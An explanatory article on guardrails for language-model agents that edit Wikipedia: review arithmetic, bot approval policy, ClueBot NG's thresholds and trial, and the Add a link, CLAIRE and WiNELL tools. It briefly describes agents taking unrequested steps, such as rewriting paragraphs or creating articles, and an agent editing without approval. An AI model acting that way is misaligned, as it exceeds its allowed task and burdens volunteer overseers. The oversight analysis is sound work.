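# Guardrails for language-model agents that edit Wikipedia and other collaborative knowledge sites

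## How wiki edits are checked, and what a language-model agent changes

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and correct. It runs on a wiki, a kind of website whose readers can edit its pages in a web browser. The English edition has more than 7.2 million articles, and about 250,000 registered users edit it in a typical month. Volunteers, rather than a chief editor, review the changes, mostly after readers can already see them.

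Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do some of this editing. With the right software, a model can look up a source, rewrite a sentence and save the page without a person directing each step. Such an agent might take over some of the dull work on wikis, like repairing dead links. But the system for checking edits developed around people, who edit at human speed and often learn when a colleague undoes their work. Whether a community can trust an agent with a job therefore depends on how good the agent's edits are and how many of them the volunteers can check.

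### From saving an edit to undoing it

Suppose a reader changes the population of a small town from 12,400 to 14,200, adds a reference to the national census and submits the edit. A program called the edit filter compares the change with a set of conditions and can block it. If the edit passes, the new figure goes live at once. According to *HelloFresh* (2024), a paper that tests language models on real editing decisions, volunteers can edit most pages directly, even without an account, though administrators have protected some pages against vandalism.

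Each saved edit adds a revision to the page's history, which keeps the old versions, and anyone can compare two revisions line by line. The edit also appears on the recent changes page, a running list that patrollers (volunteers who look for bad edits) can filter to show, for example, only edits by newcomers or edits to articles about living people. By default the list leaves out most edits by bots, according to Wikipedia's help page on recent changes. A bot is a program that edits a wiki automatically, usually by fixed rules and under an account approved through Wikipedia's process for bots. Hiding a bot's edits makes sense when it corrects the same misspelling ten thousand times. But a language-model agent's edits differ from one another, and labeling them as bot edits would hide them from many patrollers.

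Patrollers do not read every edit, and software steers them towards some. A machine-learning service called ORES scored edits by how likely they were to be damaging, and the recent changes page flagged those above certain thresholds. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) compared edits just below and just above a threshold, which had nearly the same scores. Editors reverted 24.3% to 25.8% of the edits just below the "likely damaging" threshold and 46.1% to 48.7% of those just above it, so the flag nearly doubled the chance of a revert. They reverted under 6% of edits just below the lower "maybe damaging" threshold, though edits with such low scores are presumably better to begin with.

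Any user can revert an edit, which means undoing it and restoring the earlier version of the page. Suppose a patroller opens the census table, finds 12,400, and reverts the edit because the reader had swapped two digits. Wikipedia's recent changes patrol page also recommends warning the user, partly to teach newcomers, and looking through the user's other contributions, which often have similar problems. According to *HelloFresh*, Wikipedia received around 7 million edits in January 2024, and editors reverted about 300,000 of them, roughly 4%.

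Many reverts come quickly. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, followed more than 33,000 newcomers to English Wikipedia who had asked a volunteer mentor a question. Over two-week windows, 12,666 of the newcomers' article edits were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers themselves undid 1,375 of these, typically after a minute, and other editors reverted the rest after a median of 105 minutes. That median excludes errors that took more than two days to find, and some take far longer. In 2005 an anonymous editor added a claim to the journalist John Seigenthaler's biography that he had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassination, and it stayed up for four months.

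Errors are more likely to last when they look sound. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) covers 845 problematic citations to retracted scientific papers. Editors had removed 464 of them and added a note about the retraction to another 103, which left 278, or 32.9%, uncorrected when the researchers collected their data. Some of these citations may have been fine when someone added them, but nothing on the page shows that the papers were later retracted, so a reviewer has to look them up to find out.

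### Checking before readers see the edit

Some wikis review edits before publication. German Wikipedia uses FlaggedRevs, a software extension that shows readers the last version a reviewer has accepted while newer edits await review. English Wikipedia uses a lighter form, called pending changes, on selected pages. FlaggedRevs has no explicit way to disapprove an edit, according to *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), a study of 17 language editions. A reviewer who objects reverts the edit, as on any other page.

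Checking edits before most readers see them causes delays. Moderators who spoke to the researchers for *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) named scale as one of their main worries about FlaggedRevs, and the researchers gathered figures on waiting times from 11 language editions. As the backlog of unreviewed edits grows, readers see an increasingly outdated version of the article, which is most harmful for breaking news. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has a similar queue for the edits its users suggest. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) proposes ranking that queue by the predicted probability that reviewers will reject each edit, so that they can focus on the doubtful ones.

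### The core content policies

Reviewers judge an edit against many rules, but three of them, the core content policies, decide most questions about what an article may contain.

Verifiability means readers can check a statement against a published source. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a citation for quotations and for anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, and the source must directly support the statement. The town's population of 14,200 breaks this policy because the census table exists but gives a different number, which editors call failed verification.

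English Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy asks editors to "document and explain major points of view, giving due weight for their prominence" (quoted in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, 2025). Suppose a town is planning a bypass, and newspapers have covered supporters and opponents about equally. An article with five paragraphs on the opponents and one line on the supporters breaks the policy, even if every sentence is true.

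Wikipedia's "no original research" policy limits articles to conclusions that others have already published. For example, an editor might find one source for the closure of a town's factory in 2009 and another for a fall in its population by 2011, then write that the closure drove people away. That causal claim breaks the policy because it has no source, even though both facts do.

Some of these violations are easier to catch than others. A patroller can check the census figure by opening one table, and a program might be able to do the same. A person judging due weight has to know roughly what all the good sources contain, and reasonable editors disagree about how much weight is due.

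### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a system trained on text that produces text in answer to a prompt. The prompt is all of the model's input, such as instructions, the article, a source, and perhaps a list of rules. The model builds its answer one small piece at a time. It computes how probable each possible next piece is, and the software usually picks one of the likelier ones with some randomness.

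An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools. When the model's output calls for a search or a page save, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This cycle can repeat dozens of times without a person directing any step. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its edits.

Unlike a spelling bot, a language-model agent can respond to the same instruction with different edits. Asked twice to fix the references in a town's article, it may repair a dead link the first time and replace a census citation with a newspaper story the second. Its mistakes can also be harder to spot than vandalism, which often contains obscenities or broken formatting. A model's false sentence can be as fluent and neatly footnoted as its true ones, so a patroller has to open the source to tell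 them apart. An agent may also take steps that nobody asked for. After fixing the references, it might rewrite a paragraph to suit the new source, or start a second article, if its account has the permissions.

Part of this problem arises even when a person saves the edit. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites earlier research in which language models made complex editing tasks easier to take on but shifted the work of evaluating and verifying the text onto editors. English Wikipedia's 2026 rule on language models restricts what its editors may do with such text. An agent can add to the problem by saving text that no person has read.

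### Three guardrails

One guardrail is to limit the agent's task tightly. In a bounded task, the operator or the community specifies what the agent may change, where, and how often. For example, the agent might be allowed only to replace dead reference links in articles about towns, up to 50 a day. In an open-ended task, the agent chooses its own subjects and kinds of edit.

Another guardrail is in-prompt policy, which means editing rules included in the model's instructions. An operator might paste the neutrality policy above a request to rewrite the paragraph on the bypass. Nothing outside the model enforces the rule, and the model may interpret it differently than an editor would. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites research that found systematic differences between how models and editors interpret neutrality.

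Staged deployment expands an agent's permissions in steps, each depending on how the last one went. For example, a person might approve each of the agent's first 100 edits before publication, and let it publish without approval only if almost all of them were sound.

A limit such as "Make no more than 50 edits a day" is in-prompt policy when it is only written in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow. The limit is stronger as a software check, in which a separate program counts the edits and refuses the fifty-first, whatever text the model produces.

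### Ways to bound a task

The instruction "fix the references" can mean a very small job or a very large one. The table uses invented examples to show what an operator or a community can specify.

| What to bound | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent may touch | The web address inside a reference | Any sentence in the article |
| Pages | A fixed list of 500 town articles | Every article, biographies of living people included |
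| Number of edits | 50 a day, with a program that refuses more | As many as the agent produces |
| Checking by software | A program can test whether the new link opens | Only a person can judge whether the paragraph is neutral |
| Undoing | One revert restores the page | Other editors have since built on the new text |

A program can confirm that a link opens and that no number in the article has changed, but the linked page may still not support the sentence. Mistakes also get harder to undo over time. An edit is easy to revert on the day it is made, but a month later someone may have rewritten the passage around the mistake, and an editor then has to repair it by hand. Fifty edits a day to articles that few people watch can therefore do more lasting harm than the same number on busy pages.

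### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent makes n edits a day, a share e of them contains an error, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors. Then

n × e × (1 − c)

errors stay on the wiki each day. If reviewers can handle r edits a day and r is below n, the backlog grows by n − r edits a day.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 200 edits a day, and 3% of them, or 6, contain an error. Reviewers catch 80% of these errors, which leaves 1.2 a day in place, or 36 over thirty days. If the reviewers can check only 150 edits a day, the backlog of unreviewed edits grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,500 after thirty days.

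Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors in the edits they check will catch 80% of all errors only if they check every edit. If they check 150 edits a day after publication, another 50 a day go live unchecked. If they pick the 150 at random, they find 3.6 of the day's 6 errors and 2.4 remain, twice as many as before. Review before publication lowers that number to 0.9 a day, because only reviewed edits can reach readers. But 50 edits a day then join the queue, 48 or 49 of them good, and after a month a new edit waits ten days for review. Ranking the queue by risk helps if the scores are informative. If the 150 riskiest edits contained 90% of the errors, then with review after publication about 1.7 errors a day would remain. But a fluent false sentence with a plausible footnote may well get a low risk score.

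The guardrails affect different parts of the sum. Task limits keep n low, and they can raise c, because a reviewer who knows that only a link should have changed can quickly spot any other change. In-prompt policy mainly lowers e, and only to the extent that the model follows it. Staged deployment keeps n below r while the operator measures e, which takes many edits. For example, an agent that makes errors in 3% of its edits has about a 5% chance of making none in its first 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

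The value of r isn't fixed either, because volunteers can sometimes take on more work. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of newcomers asking a question each month, per available mentor, rose from 1.2 in mid-2023 to 6.7 in March 2025, while the share of questions without a reply stayed between 22% and 28% in every year of the study. This is only weak evidence that patrollers could take on as much extra work, because answering a question is different from checking a footnote. Reviewers could also raise c by reverting anything that looks suspicious, but they would then revert some edits made by people. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, whom Zhou and colleagues cite, found that newcomers were less likely to stay after experienced editors reverted them, even when the revert was justified, and some of the newcomers who left would have become reviewers.

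## Wikipedia's approval process for bots

English Wikipedia has long deployed bots in stages. An operator describes the task in writing, answers questions about it and runs a short supervised trial before the bot may edit articles unattended. ClueBot NG, which went through this process, finds vandalism with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Its trial in 2010 raised many of the questions that a language-model agent's trial would.

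### From a written request to a trial

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator must first submit a request for approval that states precisely what the bot will do, whether it runs automatically or with human help, and how often and how fast it will edit. The request should also link to discussions in which other editors agreed that they want the task done. The operator should be an editor in good standing who has experience with this kind of work. Before approval, the bot may make only a few test edits on pages such as the sandbox, or edit pages in the operator's own user space.

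The operator of the dead-link agent in the earlier example might write, "The bot replaces dead web addresses in the references of 500 town articles with archived copies. It runs once a day and makes at most 50 edits." Reviewers could not test a vaguer request, such as one to "improve articles about towns."

Next, the Bot Approvals Group and any other interested editors ask questions about the request. The group consists of volunteers with programming experience whose membership the community approves. Wikipedia's glossary of bot terms lists two criteria for a request: whether editors agree on the task, and whether the bot is technically sound. A technically sound bot can therefore be rejected because editors don't want its edits. According to the policy, agreement among a few people on a quiet talk page has often led to controversy once the wider community noticed. The group therefore often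 asks operators to post a notice where the affected editors will see it.

A member of the group then usually approves a short trial and sets its limits. In 2008, an editor on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page put the typical limit at 50 or 100 edits (*Bot policy/Archive 23*). The editor was replying to a colleague who had found that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. During the trial, the bot must run slowly enough for people to review its edits, and the operator must check them and repair any mistakes.

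After the trial, the group can approve the task, decline it or ask for a longer trial. It can also approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial, especially for operators it trusts. An approved bot normally gets the "bot" flag, which hides its edits from the default recent changes list. Fewer people then see the bot's edits even though it is making more of them, so the trial may be the closest inspection it gets.

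### Approval for one task

Approval covers only the task in the request. In the policy's example, the operator of a bot that removes deleted categories from articles would need further approval before the bot could also remove deleted files. Small changes, such as bug fixes, usually need no new request.

The operator is responsible for everything the bot does, and for repairing any damage and answering questions promptly and politely. The operator should not answer from the bot's account, because that account exists only for the approved task. An agent that replied to complaints about its own edits would break this rule.

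By convention, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. That allows 28,800 edits a day, far more than volunteers could read, so a language-model agent would need a much lower cap.

Many bots also have a stop button. *User:ClueBot NG* names two operators who take responsibility for the bot and links to a page that administrators can change to "False" to turn it off. If a bot has no stop button or ignores it, an administrator can block its account. Administrators can also block any bot that runs without approval or outside its terms. For a language-model agent, the program that runs the model should itself check the stop page and end the loop when the agent has been turned off.

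### Tasks that normally need a person

The policy restricts some kinds of work regardless of the bot's quality. Bots should not put people into categories, and they need approval to create articles on a large scale, loosely understood as more than 25 or 50 pages. The broadest restriction covers context-sensitive changes, meaning edits that would normally need a person's attention. These include spelling corrections, because a misspelled word may, for example, be part of a quotation from an old letter, where the original spelling should stay.

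An unsupervised bot can make such changes only in two exceptional cases. In the first, the operator can show that the bot will make no wrong edits, perhaps because it works once through a complete list that people can check. In the second, the community agrees to let the bot run unsupervised anyway, as it has for reverting vandalism at an accepted error rate.

This restriction matters a great deal for language models because they outperform simple programs mostly on context-sensitive tasks. An operator cannot show that a model will never make a mistake when it rewrites a paragraph, so the operator must measure the model's error rate and persuade the community to accept it.

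The policy's May 2024 text does not mention language models. Editors were still debating how it applied to them in early 2026, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a blog post about an agent that edited without approval that March. Some argued that the policy's rule on "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that an agent can cause concern even when it edits at a human pace and volume. That objection has some force against the rule, which mainly concerns fast or large-scale editing, but less against the policy's definition of a bot, which has no minimum speed and depends on whether a person still makes decisions after launch. Under that definition, an agent that saves five edits a day on its own needs approval, though volunteers may have trouble noticing that it is an agent.

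An approved bot must also follow Wikipedia's other rules. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that editors tightened a separate guideline in March 2026 to bar text generated by language models from new and existing articles, partly because of AI agents. A request for a bot that writes article prose would now probably fail for that reason alone. A bot that uses a model only to choose between two archived copies of a web page might have a better chance of approval.

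### How ClueBot NG scores an edit

ClueBot NG reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia, usually within seconds. Earlier anti-vandalism bots used simple rules and lists of suspicious words. They caught only about 5% to 10% of vandalism, according to ClueBot NG's user page, and made many mistakes because most of the words also have legitimate uses.

ClueBot NG instead learns from edits that people have labeled as vandalism or constructive. Separate parts of the program count how often each word and each two-word phrase appear in the two groups. If 90 vandal edits and 10 constructive ones had added the word "stupid", for example, the word would raise an edit's probability of vandalism, while a word like "census" would probably lower it. The neural network combines these results with many other statistics about the edit, all scaled to between 0 and 1, into one score in the same range. A rude word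 can therefore count for less when the rest of the edit looks normal, and the network can catch vandalism that contains no known bad words.

The bot treats an edit as vandalism if its score is above a threshold. The operators set this threshold indirectly by choosing a maximum false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly classify as vandalism. The software runs the network on labeled edits that it did not use for training and finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding this rate. For example, with 10,000 good edits and a maximum rate of 0.1%, at most 10 good edits may score above the threshold.

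The operators could have chosen the threshold that classifies the most edits correctly, which according to the user page would be over 90% of them. But if a tenth of all edits are vandalism, a bot that never reverted anything would also be right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy also counts wrongly reverting a newcomer the same as missing an obscenity, and the community may not consider the two equally bad.

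Ordinary software checks can stop the bot from reverting an edit that the network has flagged. The bot doesn't revert users who are on a whitelist or who have many edits and few warnings. It also normally reverts the same user on the same page only once a day, so someone whose good edit it has removed can make the edit again. These checks reduce the number of wrong reverts, but the whitelist and the exemption for users with many edits protect established editors, not newcomers.

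### The trade-off on 100,000 edits

According to the bot's user page, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism at an older setting that tolerates a 0.25% false-positive rate, and about 40% at the current setting of 0.1%. Both figures leave out the final software checks.

Suppose 100,000 edits arrive and 10% of them are vandalism. The bot then faces 10,000 vandal edits and 90,000 good ones.

| | 0.25% setting | 0.1% setting |
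|---|---|---|
| Vandal edits reverted | 5,500 | 4,000 |
| Vandal edits missed | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Good edits reverted | 225 | 90 |
| Share of reverts that are wrong | 3.9%, or 1 in 25 | 2.2%, or 1 in 45 |

The stricter setting wrongly reverts 135 fewer good edits but lets through another 1,500 vandal edits, about 11 for each good edit spared. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the community values patrollers' time against newcomers' goodwill. Patrollers can still revert the vandal edits later, though readers may see them first. A newcomer who leaves after a wrong revert may never come back, which is a reason to prefer the stricter setting.

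The results also depend on how common vandalism is. Suppose only 4% of edits are vandalism, which is about the share of all edits that editors reverted in January 2024. At the 0.25% setting, the bot would revert 2,200 vandal edits and 240 good ones, so about 1 revert in 10 would be wrong. At the 0.1% setting, about 1 in 18 would be wrong. The bot is the same as in the earlier example, but there are fewer vandal edits for it to find among the good ones.

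An agent that looks for failed verification or biased sentences would face the same problem. If only a few sentences in a hundred have the fault, many of the agent's "corrections" can damage sound text even when its false-positive rate is low.

### The argument over ClueBot NG's trial

Editors argued about these numbers during the bot's trial in November and December 2010. The operators had first tolerated a false-positive rate of 0.5%, then lowered it to 0.25% because editors preferred that, as the developer recounts in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). An editor who had reviewed hundreds of the bot's edits still thought this was too high. Assuming that 10% of edits were malicious and that the bot caught 60% of them, the editor calculated that 1 revert in 28 was wrong, or 90 out of 2,500 a day. The editor added that most of the people affected were newcomers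 with fewer than ten edits.

The developer, Christopher Breneman, answered that the bot could halve the work of volunteers who fight vandalism and free them to write articles. He also stressed that 0.25% was a share of good edits. His critics wanted to know what share of the bot's reverts were wrong, since people judge human patrollers that way. One critic pointed out that if a stricter threshold halved both the false positives and the vandalism caught, the share of wrong reverts would stay the same. This is correct in principle, but in the bot's published figures the stricter setting lowers the false-positive rate by 60% and the catch rate by only about 27%, which suggests that a smaller share of its reverts would be wrong.

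The same critic proposed running the bot without live edits while people checked what it would have reverted, or using its scores in Huggle, a program that shows patrollers suspicious edits and leaves the decision to them. A higher false-positive rate would be acceptable if a person confirmed each revert. Breneman replied that reading all the proposed reverts would take about a hundred times as long as handling the mistakes, since only around 1% of the reverts were wrong, and that volunteers wouldn't label edits for a bot that did nothing. His argument is somewhat persuasive for vandalism, where the bot makes thousands of simple decisions a day, but people could feasibly read every proposal from an agent that makes 50 edits a day.

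In another exchange, an unregistered user whose edit the bot had wrongly reverted found the procedure for reporting errors so daunting that they didn't bother, and suspected that most newcomers wouldn't either. Breneman explained that the 0.25% came from a random sample of edits that people had checked, so unreported errors did not affect it. This is a good reason to measure an agent's error rate from a random sample rather than from complaints, which mostly reveal the errors that annoy people who know how to report them.

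### When the bot stopped, and when bots undid each other

ClueBot NG, which the Bot Approvals Group approved, went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used these outages as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). While the bot was down, people and other tools still eventually undid the damaging edits, but reverts took almost twice as long overall.

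The study is now old, and Wikipedia's tools have changed, but it suggests that the bot's main benefit was speed, at least for damage that human patrollers could recognise. It also shows a drawback of relying on automation, since volunteers had to take over the work whenever the bot failed. A community that lets an agent repair its references should expect some of the old backlog to return if the operator loses interest or a company withdraws the model.

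Approval also tests each bot mostly on its own, so it doesn't establish how bots affect one another. Tsvetkova and colleagues studied these interactions in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), using edits from 2001 to 2010 in 13 language editions. They found that bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the ten years, compared with an average of 3 times for people reverting other people. They described many of the exchanges between bots as conflicts that could last for years.

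Geiger and Halfaker disputed this the same year, in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the analysis, looked at what the bots were doing in each case, and found that most of the apparent fights were routine maintenance. For example, when an editor renames an article, a bot updates any older title that redirects to it. If someone later changes the name back, another bot restores the redirect's earlier target. A comparison of page versions counts this as one bot reverting another, although both did their jobs correctly.

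Geiger and Halfaker make the stronger argument about bot conflict, because counting reverts does not separate disagreements from updates. But their finding concerns bots with fixed and mostly compatible tasks. Two language-model agents told to "improve the wording" could keep rewriting each other's sentences, and each edit might look reasonable on its own. Reviewers of such an agent's trial should read the reverted edits as well as count them, and check which other agents work on the same pages.

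### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the dead-link agent makes 50 trial edits and reviewers find no errors. Its true error rate could still be well above zero, because even an error-prone agent will sometimes make 50 correct edits by chance.

If the agent makes an error in a share e of its edits, and the errors are independent of one another, its chance of making n clean edits in a row is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

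(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no errors in 50 edits, the agent's error rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, an agent making 200 edits a day would make 12 errors a day. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 edits and find no errors, which would take 100 hours at two minutes an edit.

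ClueBot NG's trial shows how easily people read too much into a clean result. In late November 2010 Breneman raised the threshold until none of the 963 good edits in his test set scored above it, and concluded that the false-positive rate should now be approximately 0.1%. That was a fair best guess, but the 95% upper bound for 963 clean edits is about 0.31%, so the test could not rule out that the rate was still as high as the 0.25% his critics had objected to. The final software checks would have lowered the number of wrong reverts, but the test did not measure by how much. Breneman also mentioned a user who had gone through more than 100 of the bot's reverts to find one mistake. That is encouraging, but it is consistent with an error rate of up to roughly 3% of reverts, which is higher than the 1 in 45 (2.2%) in the table above.

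The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every error, but language models' mistakes are easy to miss. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after a clean trial of 50 edits rises from 6% to about 7.5%.

The trial edits also have to be independent. If all 50 replace links to the same census website, they are closer to one test repeated 50 times, and a trial without errors is little evidence that the agent can handle links to newspapers. A trial should instead use pages chosen at random from the whole list that the agent will later work on.

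Even a large, well-chosen trial only measures the system that made the edits. Updating the language model or changing a sentence in its prompt can change how it edits. A reviewer can read a code change to a simple bot and work out which edits it affects, but nobody can do this reliably for a change to a language model or its prompt. After such a change, the old trial edits no longer support any particular bound on the error rate.

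New kinds of pages can cause the same problem even when the program stays the same. During its trial, ClueBot NG restored vandalism to an article by undoing another editor's repair. Breneman explained that the bot's training data contained few or no examples of people reverting vandalism. The bot's user page describes a related failure. The software that collected the training data produced slightly different data from the software the bot used live, which may have made the live bot much less effective until its developers fixed the problem and retrained it.

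The bot policy lets operators make small changes without a new request, which works for a bot that archives old discussions. For a language-model agent, the approval should specify the model version, the prompt and the kinds of pages, and a change to any of them should require a new trial. X's Community Notes also tests AI note writers before admitting them, and a pass there likewise covers only the version tested. Some companies update a model without changing its name, so an operator may not know a new trial is due. Reviewers can partly guard against this by checking a random sample of the agent's edits every week and pausing the agent when the error rate rises.

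## Tools that propose an edit and leave the decision to a person

Even after a careful trial, an approved bot saves most of its edits before anyone has read them. In a more cautious design, the software cannot save edits. It proposes an edit or points out a possible mistake, and a person decides what to do. The software's bad edits then reach readers only if someone accepts them.

These tools differ in how much of the work they do, and a tool that does more leaves its reviewer more to check. "Add a link" only suggests where one article could link to another. CLAIRE searches Wikipedia for statements that contradict each other, and WiNELL drafts whole sentences from the news.

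### Add a link

Many Wikipedia articles, especially new ones and those in smaller languages, contain few links to other articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that operates Wikipedia, built the "Add a link" tool to fill these gaps and give newcomers an easy first edit. *A Multilingual Entity Linking System for Wikipedia with a Machine-in-the-Loop Approach* (Gerlach, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

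The software scans an article for phrases of up to ten words that editors have already used as link text elsewhere in the same language edition. It tries longer phrases first and ignores any phrase that editors link in fewer than 6.5% of the places where it appears. For each remaining phrase, it lists the articles that the phrase has linked to before. The word "Mercury", for example, might have linked to the planet, the metal and the Roman god. It removes some kinds of articles from the list, such as those about calendar years, because volunteers had advised against linking to them.

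A statistical model then estimates the probability that an editor would make each link. The estimate depends on how often the phrase has linked to that article, how closely the phrase matches the title, how similar the two articles are, and whether people tend to read both in one session. The software suggests a link only if this probability exceeds a threshold.

Gerlach and colleagues tested several thresholds on sentences from which they had removed the links. The table gives their results for English. Precision is the share of suggested links that editors had made, and recall is the share of editors' links that the software found.

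| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Estimated articles with at least five suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69.3% | 59.0% | 2.1 million |
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 45.7% | 900,000 |
| 0.8 | 91.8% | 22.5% | 81,000 |
| 0.9 | 95.4% | 9.1% | 6,000 |

The strictest setting is the most accurate but leaves newcomers with almost nothing to do. (The estimate of 6,000 articles rests on a single article in a sample of 1,000.) ClueBot NG's operators faced a similar trade-off, but their bot acts alone, so a mistake removes somebody's work. A newcomer can reject a mistaken link suggestion in a few seconds, so Gerlach and colleagues didn't need near-perfect suggestions. They wanted them to be right often enough that volunteers would not become demoralized.

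Once the software knew which phrase to link, it chose the correct target about 95% of the time or more in every language tested. Deciding whether to link a phrase was much harder. DBpedia Spotlight, a general program for identifying people, places and concepts in text, reached only 47% precision on the English sentences. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that it often identified the right article but suggested links that Wikipedia's editors would not want. A language-model agent could easily have the same problem, because an edit can be factually correct and still break a community's conventions.

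A newcomer chooses an article from a list, reads a short explanation and answers "yes", "no" or "skip" to each suggested link. The software saves the accepted links as one edit, which patrollers can inspect like any other. Before the launch, one volunteer for each language judged the suggestions in 60 random articles. The volunteers approved 92% of the links in Arabic, 78% in English and 70% in Czech, though some of the difference may reflect how strict each volunteer was. If errors are independent, a newcomer who accepted five suggestions without reading them would, at the English rate, add five good links only about 29% of the time (0.78^5 ≈ 0.29).

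The tool therefore depends on newcomers checking its suggestions carefully. Ten people with little experience of Wikipedia tried a prototype and understood that a model had produced the suggestions and that they had to judge each one. But they were talking through their decisions for researchers, and people may be less careful on their own. The Foundation later reported from a controlled experiment that newcomers offered the task were more likely to make a first edit and to return, and less likely to have their edits reverted. The lower revert rate is encouraging but doesn't prove that the links were good, since patrollers may not bother to remove a link that is merely pointless.

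Add a link is not a language-model agent, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate an agent that writes prose would be. It cannot change a sentence or invent a source, so its worst possible suggestion is a useless or misdirected link, which a person can usually recognise from one sentence. An operator could, however, limit a language model in the same way by having it return only a phrase and an article title. A separate program would check that both exist before showing the suggestion to anyone, so no text that the model produced could enter the article.

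### CLAIRE: finding contradictions

Mistakes already in Wikipedia are harder to find because each statement can look fine on its own. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article gave a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, a language-model agent that searches Wikipedia for contradictions. A language model first splits the text into single facts, such as "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936". For each fact, CLAIRE retrieves passages with a similar meaning from a copy of Wikipedia, 15 per search. It compares them with the fact and uses the results to write the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also check whether two similar names refer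 to the same person, or prompt a model to explain an unfamiliar term. It then scores the likelihood of a contradiction from 0 to 1 and shows the user the evidence.

CLAIRE does not decide which statement is wrong. Costa's case is fairly easy because of his birth date, but if two articles give different founding dates for a town, an editor has to check the original sources.

The researchers tested CLAIRE on 478 facts that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, it classified 69.3% correctly. Always answering "consistent" would have been right 59% of the time. A simpler system, which searched once and then had the model classify the fact, reached 69.0%, so CLAIRE's repeated searches barely improved its accuracy.

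CLAIRE's scores were slightly better at ranking facts. A randomly chosen inconsistent fact had a 75.1% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen consistent one, compared with 73.0% for the simpler system and 50% for guessing. Current models might do better, but switching models can also make the ranking worse. In a separate test with the same prompt, o3-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, gave nearly all facts scores close to 0 or 1, and CLAIRE's ranking result fell from 80.9% to 68.1%.

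The benchmark may also overstate CLAIRE's performance, because the people who labeled the facts had read its findings first. If CLAIRE had failed to retrieve a contradiction, they would probably have labeled the fact consistent.

For this test, the researchers selected facts that were likely to have problems, so about 41% were inconsistent, far more than in ordinary articles. They also ran CLAIRE on 700 facts chosen at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 were inconsistent. The 21 false alarms were only about 3% of the other 677 facts but nearly half of CLAIRE's flags. ClueBot NG has the same problem when vandalism is rare.

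Many of CLAIRE's false alarms involve differences that an informed reader would accept. In one article, a five-cent subway fare from 1904 is worth $2 in 2023 money, while in another it is worth about $1.70. The first figure may have been rounded. CLAIRE also treated people with the same name as one person and compared facts from different periods as if they described the same moment. Automatically "correcting" everything it flagged would have damaged sound text in such cases.

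The researchers then gave the tool to eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with a browser extension that highlighted what CLAIRE had flagged, and 30 minutes on a different article without it, where they could use search engines, chatbots and anything else they liked. With CLAIRE, they found an average of 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident.

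This is good evidence that CLAIRE can help people search, but only eight people took part, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. On a typical article, more of the flags would probably be false. The editors' extra confidence could then be a drawback, because people who trust the tool more may check its flags less carefully.

One editor was impressed that the extension had shown 126 inconsistencies within a few minutes. The paid annotators who helped build the benchmark spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact, and checking all 126 at that speed would take nearly 14 hours. An experienced editor might be faster, but would also need time to correct the articles.

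### WiNELL: drafting updates from the news

WiNELL writes new text for Wikipedia articles. Gangi Reddy, Dixit and colleagues (2025) present it as a way to keep articles up to date, with people reviewing the proposed edits.

Suppose WiNELL is updating the article about the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. A language model reads the article and describes what belongs in each section, so that a new contract goes under his career and not his early life. An agent then searches for recent news and chooses a report. One model extracts possible updates from the report, and another compares them with the article and decides whether to ignore them, add them or replace existing text. If an update is trivial or already in the article, the agent searches for something else. A smaller model then rewrites the relevant paragraph, and WiNELL presents the result as a suggested edit with a citation.

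The researchers trained this smaller model on past edits by people to add important facts without copying a journalist's opinions. In a test on more than 600 examples, the model included 91.7% of the key facts and 18.7% of the commentary it should have left out. GPT-4o, without this training, included 91.3% of the key facts but 53.1% of the commentary, even though the researchers' editing prompt asks for only objective information. Training on examples of good edits seems to have worked better than the written rule alone. However, the test was somewhat artificial because GPT-4o had written much of the "news" and deliberately added commentary to it.

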